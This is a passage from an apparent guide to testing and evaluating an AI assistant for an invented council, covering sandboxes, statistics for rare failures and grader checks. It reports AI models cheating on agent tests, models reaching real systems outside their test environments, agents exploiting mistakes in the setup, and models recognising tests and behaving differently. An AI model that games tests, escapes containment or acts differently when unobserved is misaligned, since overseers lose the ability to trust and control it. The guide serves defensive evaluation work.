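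The programme's pilot, in January 2025, covered three scenarios and just over 500 interactions (NIST, 2025). The assessment drew on annotated conversations and on questionnaires that the testers filled in, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST provided the software for testing and scoring, and also had to recruit, enrol and manage the testers (NIST, *ARIA Program Companion Document*). Few councils could afford to do the same.

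A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably not appear in a test of 500. The council should therefore use a small group of people to find unexpected problems, and larger automated runs to estimate how often known problems occur. Recruited testers also have no rent at stake, so they may calmly ask a second question where a frightened tenant would give up.

### Working copies and closed settings

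A copy of the working system contains everything the live service has except real people and their records. For the council, that means the assistant with its instructions, a copy of the benefit pages, and a calendar of invented appointments. To check for the outdated deadline, testers could change the date on the copied page and ask the assistant about it before its next update. To test many such cases without waiting in real time, they would need a clock they could set themselves.

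The test copy of the calendar is useful only while it matches the live one. If the supplier changes how the live calendar reports a failed booking and nobody updates the copy, the assistant may pass every test and then misread the failure in live use.

Agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools, may need stricter isolation. A sandbox is a closed setting that restricts which files, services and networks an agent can reach. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) points out that testing an agent raises extra questions about its reliability, how the sandbox is configured and how the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) is designed. The council's assistant can book, move and cancel appointments, which makes it an agent, though a limited one.

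Isolation can make a task easier or harder than it would be in real life. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model Claude Mythos on a simulated company network, and on some runs the model completed a 32-step attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, highlighted the institute's caveat that its test networks had no active defenders or alerts. The result therefore shows that the model could link the steps together, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

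A test of the council's assistant could likewise overstate the risk. An impostor might cancel ten appointments in a row in the test environment, where no officers are at work, while in the live service someone might notice after two. The test could also understate the risk, because an empty test calendar never slows down and the real one may slow down every Monday morning.

### Testing the whole system

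The council should test the complete assistant, including the parts that are not AI. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) contrasts this approach with academic evaluations, which typically test a machine learning model on its own.

For example, the assistant wrongly refused the retired resident because its search found the page about the savings limit but missed the page about the pension exemption. If testers had given both pages directly to the language model, it might well have answered correctly, and they would have passed a system that still turned her away.

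Testing the model alone afterwards helps to find the cause of a fault. If the model answers correctly when it has both pages, the supplier should work on the search. If it still ignores the exemption, combining the pages will not be enough.

The same 2023 paper notes that proper testing may favour a simpler model that is easier to assess and still does the job. The council might not need a language model for part of the work. A web form with five yes-or-no questions has at most 32 combinations of answers, so an officer could check them all in a day. The form could not handle a rambling question about a landlord, but it would ask everyone about the pension.

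NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* shows a simple interface for testing a complete application. It has three commands, which open a session, send text and get a response, and close the session. The council could ask its supplier for a similar interface, but it would also need a record of the assistant's searches and bookings, because the text of a reply cannot show whether an appointment exists.

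### Realistic data without real people

The council's own records are the easiest source of realistic data, but also the most dangerous. Removing names may not be enough to protect tenants' privacy. Anyone who lives nearby could recognise a family from a record of a tenant with seven children and a guide dog.

The council could instead use synthetic records, which are invented but imitate the form and variety of real ones. A program can generate thousands of them from statistics about real cases. But it may leave out unusual combinations, and if it fits the real data too closely, it may reproduce a real person's details. Officers can also write records by hand, which takes longer but lets them decide which rules each record tests.

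The assistant cannot open claims, so the council can test it with little more than invented residents and a calendar. Officers could write 200 household profiles and work out each household's entitlement. They should include far more people with unusual circumstances than would turn up by chance. If only 50 of 40,000 monthly conversations involve the exempting pension, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Twenty profiles with that pension would let testers examine how the assistant handles it, but they could not then treat the error rate across all profiles as the rate residents would experience.

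If every resident is called "Test User" and lives at 1 Test Street, the model may detect the test and behave differently. Invented names and addresses should look ordinary but belong to nobody. UK testers can use the telephone numbers that the regulator Ofcom sets aside for television and radio drama.

### Stand-ins for connected services

A stand-in replaces a real service, accepting the same requests and returning the same kinds of reply. The council needs one for the appointment calendar and another for any text messages that confirm a booking.

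The stand-in calendar must be able to fail, because one that always works would never trigger a false confirmation. Testers should be able to make the calendar:

- answer normally;
- give no answer;
- answer after the assistant has stopped waiting;
- report that someone else has just taken the slot.

Testers should then check the calendar itself. The assistant may say "Your appointment is confirmed for Thursday" when no appointment exists, and a marker who reads only the conversation could give it full marks. If the calendar's response is delayed, the assistant may instead apologise that a booking failed when it had gone through.

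### Typical and hostile users

Most test conversations should resemble the council's ordinary ones, including those with relatives and people who write little English. To test whether the assistant serves some residents less well, officers can write two sets of messages for the same household, one in fluent English and one in halting English. If the assistant asks about the pension in only one version, the household's circumstances cannot explain the difference. Officers should run each pair several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same words.

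Testers also need separate sessions in which they play hostile users, who can pose as relatives or council staff. For more ideas, they could consult the draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents that NIST (2026) published on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The catalogue covers attacks at different stages of a system's life, so a council that buys a finished assistant can leave some of them to the supplier.

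*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues for involving the public in more than testing finished systems. For example, a debt adviser could help the council decide what counts as a harmful answer before the first session. If the adviser joins only when testing starts, the council will already have chosen what to look for.

### Logs, resets and versions

When a test fails, the testers need to know why. For each conversation, the council should record the messages, the pages the search returned, each request to the calendar and its reply, and the time of each. With that record, an officer can see whether the assistant missed the pension exemption because it never found the page or because it found the page but didn't use it.

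According to NIST, the aim is to be able to reconstruct the chain of reasoning, tool use and other evidence behind an agent's decision. A model's written explanation of its reasoning may be incomplete or wrong, so a record of the requests it made is more reliable evidence.

Logs can also expose a false success. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* discusses how models can cheat on agent tests and how AI can be used to search transcripts for signs of cheating. In the council's case, somebody might leave the officers' answer sheet in a folder that the assistant can search. The assistant could then score well by copying the answers, and only the search log would reveal the mistake.

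Each run should start from the same state. If one test books the 10 a.m. appointment and the next asks for the same slot, the second will fail only because it ran second. Testers should restore the calendar, empty the assistant's memory of earlier conversations and reset the clock after every run. The surest method is to discard the environment and create a new one, though this takes more computing time.

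Version control means keeping a dated record of everything that could change a result. For the council, this includes:

- the model and its settings;
- the supplier's instructions to the assistant;
- the copy of the benefit pages;
- the software for search and booking;
- the test questions and the household profiles;
- the officers' marking guide.

Suppose wrong refusals fall from eight to three between May and June. If the supplier changed the model in the same month that officers relaxed the marking guide, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. The council could find out by marking the old conversations again with the new guide, provided it had kept both.

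### Planning the tests with TEVV-Athlon

A team can build all of this and still test the wrong things. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to plan tests around what an organisation needs to know. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework applies to many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. NIST released it as a draft on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October.

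Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the names of its four stages. The council might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The council states what it needs to find out, such as whether the assistant turns away eligible residents more than once in 1,000 conversations, and whether it regularly misses any exemption.
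2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests on a recorded version of the assistant.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It brings the results together, asks what they leave uncertain, and reports to the people who will decide on release.

The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made up of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks. Blocks relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure, and UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026) calls them "targeted measurement domains". On a natural reading, an Event is an occasion on which somebody tests the system, and a Tool is an instrument for collecting or analysing the data. NIST illustrates the method in the draft by constructing an example TEVV-Athlon, and adds practical guidance on carrying one out. A version for the invented council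 might include:

| Block | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Conversations with simulated residents from the 200 household profiles | A marking guide based on the full benefit rules |
| False confirmations | A booking session in which the stand-in calendar sometimes fails | A program that compares the chat log with the calendar |
| Disclosure of appointments | An afternoon in which testers pose as relatives and former partners | A log of every appointment the assistant retrieved |
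| Unequal service | Paired conversations in fluent and halting English | Two officers marking separately, without seeing each other's scores |

Planning in this order makes gaps easier to see. If the council lists "late help for people facing eviction" as a Block but has no Event for it, somebody has to add one or admit that the hazard is untested.

NIST does not provide a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, considers this a strength. He has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also reports that NIST warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. For instance, the supplier could adjust the assistant until it answered all 200 released questions correctly, without improving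 anything else. To address this, Marks says, NIST recommends using several complementary methods, including tests in realistic conditions.

This freedom means that two suppliers could each complete a TEVV-Athlon with entirely different Events, and the council would struggle to compare them. A supplier could also choose Events that its product handles well. Marks suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test. The last question is probably the most useful to a council reading a supplier's report, because the summary will seldom mention what was left out.

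### Why the environment needs its own risk assessment

A test environment can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If somebody enters the wrong address for the stand-in calendar, an afternoon of hostile testing could cancel dozens of real appointments. OpenAI (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* report that AI models under test reached real systems outside their test environments in several cases in 2026.

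The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test the cyber abilities of AI or plan to use AI in cyber defence, especially where the system can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks. It covers the whole "testing harness", meaning the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that testers use to manage and observe the AI.

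The benefit assistant is far less dangerous than an agent told to break into a network, because it cannot run code and has no reason to visit the open internet. But it has tools and credentials, so the council can use lighter versions of the same measures.

The agency recommends threat modelling, which here means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The council's list might be short:

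| What could go wrong | Control | Check before testing starts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes the live calendar | A test account with no rights in the live system | Try to make a live booking with that account and confirm that it fails |
| A confirmation reaches a real person | The environment saves messages to a file and cannot send them | Send one to a council phone and confirm that it never arrives |
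| A tester pastes in a real resident's letter | A library of invented letters, and a rule against real ones | Search the trial logs for genuine claim numbers |
| A page containing a hostile instruction goes onto the public website | Copied pages sit on a server with no connection to the live site | Try to publish a harmless page from that server |

The checks are as important as the controls, because a setting meant to block the live calendar may contain a typing error that staff will not discover by reading the plan.

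The Australian guidance also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. A credential, such as a password or digital key, proves to a service that a user or program may enter. When the council tests whether the assistant reveals appointments, the assistant needs permission to read the test calendar but not to change it. Its credential could expire at the end of each session, so that a copy left in a log or an email would no longer work.

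The agency cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. An instruction to stay within the test calendar is worth including because it removes one source of confusion, but a test account without live permissions works even if the assistant ignores the instruction.

Someone should watch for signs that the assistant has left the test environment, such as a request to an unknown address or an appointment number that is not in the invented records, so that the operators can intervene. The council should run its riskier tests when someone is available to respond, because an alert is of little use if nobody reads it until after the weekend.

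The remaining measure is to rehearse a shutdown. Suppose the council holds a drill and a tester gives the order to stop at 2 p.m. The chat window closes at once, but booking requests already queued continue until 2.20, and the only engineer who can revoke the credential is at lunch. The council would then know to empty the queue, authorise a second person to revoke access, and hold another drill. The operators should also save the logs before deleting the environment, or they may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

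US agencies made similar recommendations a month earlier for much more powerful systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the country's cyber security agency for critical infrastructure. The voluntary practices advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, to use infrastructure only once where possible, and to verify containment before resuming after an incident.

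The three agencies also ask organisations to define near-misses, events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the assistant tried to reach the live calendar and the account restriction stopped it, no resident would lose an appointment, but the council should still investigate because the wrong address would remain in the settings.

New guidance is appearing quickly. On 4 December, Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported new Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting damage if something goes wrong. All this guidance draws on established security practice and recent incidents. It is reasonable to follow, but it does not measure how much each precaution reduces risk.

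The council remains responsible for its tests even if the supplier or an outside firm runs them. The law firm Sibenco made the same point about the 2026 incidents, several of which arose at one testing company. The contract should therefore state who may open a network connection, who can stop a test, and how soon the tester must report a problem. Outside testers may also put the supplier's model at risk of theft or manipulation. This is one reason *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, calls for shared rules on secure access.

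### Realism against containment

Each connection to the outside world makes a test more realistic but also gives the system another way to affect that world. Removing the connection may change what the test measures. OpenAI explains that testers lower a model's safeguards in some cyber evaluations to measure its underlying ability, and that they may allow internet access so that agents can find their own tools, as a human attacker would. Testers would learn less about what a determined criminal could do with the model if they sealed the environment and kept every safeguard on.

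The case for containment is that tests could harm outsiders who have not agreed to take part, under conditions the testers choose. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises advice from US and Australian agencies on deploying agents. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment before efficiency gains, until security practices and evaluation methods mature. This advice applies at least as strongly to tests, because testers are often trying to provoke bad behaviour.

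Testers can often keep an agent isolated and still give it what it needs by copying part of the outside world. An agent that needs to read web pages can have a stored collection of them. If it needs to download software, testers can put approved packages on an internal server. The copy will be incomplete, and an agent that fails because a page is missing may look less capable than it is. The logs should show when that happened, so testers can add the page and repeat the run.

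Where a copy is not enough, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting the agent to a strict allowlist of addresses and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. Testers can begin with no connections and add one at a time, after checking that the previous run stayed within its limits. Someone who does not depend on the results should approve each addition. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and how it sets expectations for isolation and for when to stop.

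The council's decision is easier because its assistant searches only the council's own pages, so blocking the internet removes almost nothing a resident would notice. Connecting the test assistant to the live calendar would show how it performs on a busy Monday, but would also expose real residents' appointments to people trying to extract them. The council can instead record how slowly the live calendar responds on a Monday and give a stand-in calendar the same delays.

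The test environment cannot fully reproduce residents' circumstances. Recruited and simulated testers don't depend on the assistant's answer, so when it wrongly refuses a request, they simply stop. To learn how often real residents ask again, phone an officer or give up, the council will have to observe the assistant in limited real use, with officers ready to correct its mistakes.

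## Running the tests and judging what the results show

The council in the invented example now has a limit on wrong refusals and a safe place to test its assistant. Before testing starts, it still has to decide how many conversations to run, who will mark them and what result counts as a pass.

### The test plan

A test plan turns each hazard into a claim that a test could prove wrong, then sets a pass mark. Part of the council's plan might look like this:

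| Hazard | Claim under test | Pass mark | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | At most 1 conversation in 1,000 ends in a wrong refusal | The upper bound on the rate, explained below, is no higher than 0.1 per cent | Benefits officers, after a first sort by an AI grader |
| An exemption the assistant regularly misses | It asks about every exemption that could matter | No more than 1 miss in 20 conversations for any exemption | Benefits officers |
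| False confirmation | Every appointment it confirms is in the calendar | No false confirmation in 300 sessions with a failing calendar | A program that compares the chat log with the calendar |
| Disclosure of appointments | Its account cannot retrieve an appointment until the user has proved who they are | A single retrieval is a failure | Engineers inspect the restriction, and testers try to defeat it |

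The plan should also record how the team will choose the test conversations, how many it will run, and how it will count unclear answers and crashed sessions.

In preregistration, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model for testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes this as best practice. Drafting the report early makes the team decide how to report a failure before anyone has a reason to soften the wording.

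NIST covers similar topics in AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The draft divides evaluation into three stages: define the objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's recommendations in detail. Under the draft, evaluators designing a test should consider whether the results will allow fair comparisons, whether the conditions resemble real use, and what the test will cost. They should then look for bugs, quantify the uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts as emerging practices.

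### Checking the graders

Marking 3,000 conversations by hand would take one officer 250 hours, so the council has an AI grader sort them first. Officers then check every conversation it flags and a sample of the rest.

The international network recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This check is less reliable for rare failures, because the sample may contain none of the ones the grader missed. Suppose the AI grader passes 2,900 conversations, and officers read a random 300 of them and find no wrong refusals. If the grader had missed 27 wrong refusals, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that the sample contained none of them.

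A better check is to plant errors. Officers could write 100 varied wrong refusals, mix them in with ordinary conversations and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 90, it probably misses about one in ten. Similarly, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends trying adversarial tests first on a model known to be capable of the harm. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

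Adding AI graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth only about two independent votes. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

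The official answers may also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of the 50 tasks in a well-known set of simulated airline customer service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. A second officer should therefore work out each household's entitlement before the tests begin.

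### How many clean conversations are enough

If the assistant wrongly refuses someone in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations include no wrongful refusals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run with no wrongful refusals makes high values of *p* implausible, since a high rate would probably have produced at least one, but it does not show that *p* is zero.

By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

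(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", if *n* test conversations produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. With 100 clean conversations, the bound is about 3 per cent. Lowering it to the council's limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean conversations.

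Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who come across the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The usual margin-of-error formula is useless here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that formula for any AI test with fewer than a few hundred items.

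If one conversation fails, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one failure in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/*n*, so the council would need about 4,740 conversations to support the same limit of 0.1 per cent. With two failures it would need about 6,300. Two failures in 3,000 conversations would give an observed rate of 0.07 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 0.21 per cent. The plan therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound.

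The team also has to fix the number of conversations in advance. Suppose it runs 3,000, finds one failure and then decides to continue to 4,740 in the hope of finding no more. This gives the assistant two chances to pass, so one with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, rather than the 5 per cent the council thought it was allowing.

A strict test can also fail a good system. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the limit, would complete 3,000 conversations without a failure only 55 per cent of the time. If the council ran 10,000 conversations, it could allow up to four failures, and the same assistant would pass about 95 per cent of the time. The supplier might reasonably offer to pay for the larger test.

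Public safety benchmarks are often too small to reveal rare failures. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, examined eight, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score on a benchmark of 520 questions 59 per cent of the time. Kaur still sees some value in benchmarks, because a run of only 299 questions without a failure is enough to support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate.

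### Ways to run fewer conversations

The council tests the full mix of conversations because it can't know, before residents start using the assistant, what share of them could lead to a wrong refusal. If it knew the share, it could save work by testing only those conversations. If they made up a tenth of the total, for example, the limit for them would be 1 per cent, and about 300 conversations without a wrong refusal would be enough. But if the true share were a fifth, the same 300 would support an overall limit of only 0.2 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

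Researchers are working on more general methods. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and asks more of those. The paper reports trials with three small models on school mathematics problems. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) alters a fine-tuned model so that it fails more often, then uses those failures to estimate how often the original fails. A council that buys a closed model can't alter it like this, though its supplier might be able to.

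### Twelve failures in 3,000

In the invented example, the council runs 3,000 conversations with simulated residents, and officers confirm 12 wrong refusals. The rate is 0.4 per cent, which would mean about 160 wrong refusals in a month of 40,000 conversations. That is four times the limit, so the assistant fails.

Chance is a poor explanation for this many failures. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the council would expect three failures, and 12 or more would occur in about one in 14,000 tests of this size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 per cent, which is twice the limit, to 0.7 per cent, or roughly 80 to 280 wrong refusals a month.

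Rerunning only the 12 failed conversations and striking out any that go well the second time would bias the result, since some of the 2,988 successful conversations might also fail on a second attempt. If the AI grader missed some wrong refusals, their true rate is even higher. Such misses would not change this result, but in a test with no confirmed failures they could turn a fail into a pass.

### Test cases unlike real ones

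These figures apply to the simulated residents, and to real residents only if the two groups ask similar questions. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, using a measure of text similarity. Benchmark questions scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real messages.

Those benchmarks contain hostile requests, so they ought to differ from ordinary conversation. Kaur's comparison shows that we can learn little about ordinary use from a good score on them. It does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of attacks was available.

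For a rougher comparison, council officers could print 50 questions that residents have emailed and 50 from the simulation, remove the names, shuffle the questions and ask a colleague to sort the real ones from the simulated ones. If the colleague gets nearly all right, the simulated questions are not realistic enough, and asking how the colleague could tell will help the team improve them. The real emails should stay out of the test environment.

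The true rate of wrong refusals is above 0.4 per cent if simulated residents mention their pension more often than real ones do, and below it if the simulation includes too many people with complicated circumstances.

### Repeated trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each conversation provides new information. Suppose the council had reached 3,000 conversations by running its 200 household profiles 15 times each. If the assistant handles a profile correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the other 14 runs add less information than 14 conversations with new profiles would.

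Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between them, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always agree. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For the 200 profiles, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.4, so the 3,000 conversations count as about 1,250 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 they count as about 220, and a run with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.4 per cent. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size is an approximation.

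*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated an average of 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9, so more than 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

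The remedy is to use more scenarios. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for benchmarks that draw many questions from a few sources, and adds that small pilot studies usually estimate the correlation poorly. The council therefore has a program generate 3,000 different residents in realistic proportions and runs one test with each.

Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, but the calculation still holds as long as the council chooses the residents at random. A fault that affects everyone with a particular pension will then turn up in the tests about as often as those people do.

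### Tuning to the test

If a supplier fixes only the 12 conversations that failed, the assistant would look perfect on a retest with the same 3,000 residents but still have the same fault for everyone else. This overfitting shows up as lower accuracy on questions the supplier has not seen. For example, the assistant might correctly answer 198 of the 200 released questions (99 per cent) but only 340 of the 400 hidden ones (85 per cent).

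Testers can cause the same problem by adjusting the assistant's instructions until the score improves. The international network says that failing to keep separate data for the final test is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five items to explore by hand, then using 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. These proportions are only a starting point, because the council's final set has to contain about 3,000 conversations, however many it uses for tuning.

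Even with fresh conversations each time, repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test of 3,000 conversations. If the supplier may try five times without improving the assistant, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 23 per cent. The council should therefore allow a retest only after a documented change, and report every attempt.

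### Averages that hide subgroups

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives testers a statistical method for examining results in more detail than an average shows. It analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions, than for benchmark accuracy, because a benchmark contains only some of those questions. A reliable difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on other questions.

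A generalised linear mixed model estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from differences between questions. The rest comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks. On questions about tables of penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical arguments, scores differed less between questions, but answers to the same question varied more. A team that finds the first pattern can look for what the difficult questions have in common, while a team that finds the second has to make the system more stable.

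The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, although testers can check some of them. It also requires someone with statistical training, whom a council may have to borrow.

Small groups cause a problem that no method of analysis can solve. The exempting pension comes up so rarely that a random 3,000 conversations will include only about four that involve it. Even if all four went well, the true failure rate for that group could be as high as 53 per cent. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

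The council therefore runs 20 extra conversations for each exemption and reports them separately. The assistant passes if it misses the exemption no more than once in those 20. An assistant that missed it 80 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail, but one that missed it 10 per cent of the time would pass about 39 per cent of the time. The test therefore reliably catches exemptions that the assistant regularly misses, but not those it misses occasionally. Drug safety researchers also look at groups separately, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule of three by age and sex.

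### Inconsistent agents

A single run also cannot show whether the assistant would respond the same way again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared one answer from a small language model with its usual behaviour over 20 answers to the same prompt. For about 7.5 per cent of prompts, the single answer did not match the usual behaviour. Taking the majority of three answers reduced this to 5 per cent.

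A model can still give unsafe responses in its least random mode. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, repeated each prompt 100 times and found unsafe responses about 5.5 per cent of the time in that mode, compared with 7.6 per cent at a more random setting.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency directly in agents, which take several steps. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and the 26 airline tasks left after they removed faulty ones. Each agent attempted each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the measure is designed to ignore ability. An agent that succeeds in four of its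 five attempts scores only 0.36.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved more on the airline tasks than on the general ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The study used only two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so its results are a weak basis for predicting how a particular product will behave.

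The Princeton researchers drew on an earlier version of this work, which covered 14 models, when they criticised the draft of NIST AI 800-2. They praised its structure but objected that it concentrates on what a model can do. The draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but they want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. They also want tests with reworded requests and simulated faults, and a check on whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They add that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may suit a job where a person checks its work, but not one where it acts alone.

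The criticism is convincing for agents that act without a human check, but it applies less to some kinds of measurement. When the council estimates its overall rate of wrong refusals, it learns more from a conversation with a new resident than from a second conversation with the same one. Repeating conversations is useful afterwards, for finding the cause of a failure. If one of the 12 failed conversations fails again in all ten repeats, the supplier can probably trace the fault. If it fails in only two, the assistant may be finding the exemption page only some of the time.

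The council might want the assistant to pass a conversation to an officer whenever it is unsure. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but did not reliably improve at identifying which tasks they would fail. The council should therefore test whether the assistant hands over the right conversations before relying on it to do so.

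### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would with real users because it expects someone to check. Or it might behave worse because it infers that nothing in the test has real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

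The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. It did not measure whether they behaved differently when they recognised one. The transcripts also contained clues that real users would not supply, such as which model had written the replies, which partly affected the models' ratings.

Models seldom mention that they have noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of recognition, yet the researchers could distinguish test questions from ordinary chat by looking at the models' internal activity. The two kinds of question also differed in subject and style, which may explain part of that signal. Even so, a transcript with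 no comment about testing is weak evidence that the model did not notice. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too. This is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour than showing only that models can recognise one. The effect matters most for tests of deliberate misconduct, such as whether an agent will exceed its permissions when its actions appear to be unmonitored.

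The risk is smaller for the council. An assistant that recognises a test might ask more careful questions than it would ask a real resident, but it still won't find a page its search has missed. The council can remove obvious clues from the tests and search the logs for remarks about testing. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a marking guide that counts even tentative remarks, such as "this might be a test". The council could also show the model a mixture of test conversations and residents' emails, with personal details removed, and ask which came from tests. If the model can tell, the team should make the test conversations more realistic and report the result alongside the failure rate.

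## Trying the system on real cases before full use

The council's assistant gave 12 wrong refusals in 3,000 simulated conversations, so it is not ready to advise residents. Even a perfect score would have shown only how it handles simulated residents. The council can learn how it handles real ones by giving it influence gradually. In a shadow run, the system works on real cases but its outputs do not affect them. In a pilot, the outputs do affect real cases, but the use is limited and temporary. In a staged release, the organisation widens the use or loosens its supervision one step at a time.

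### Shadow runs

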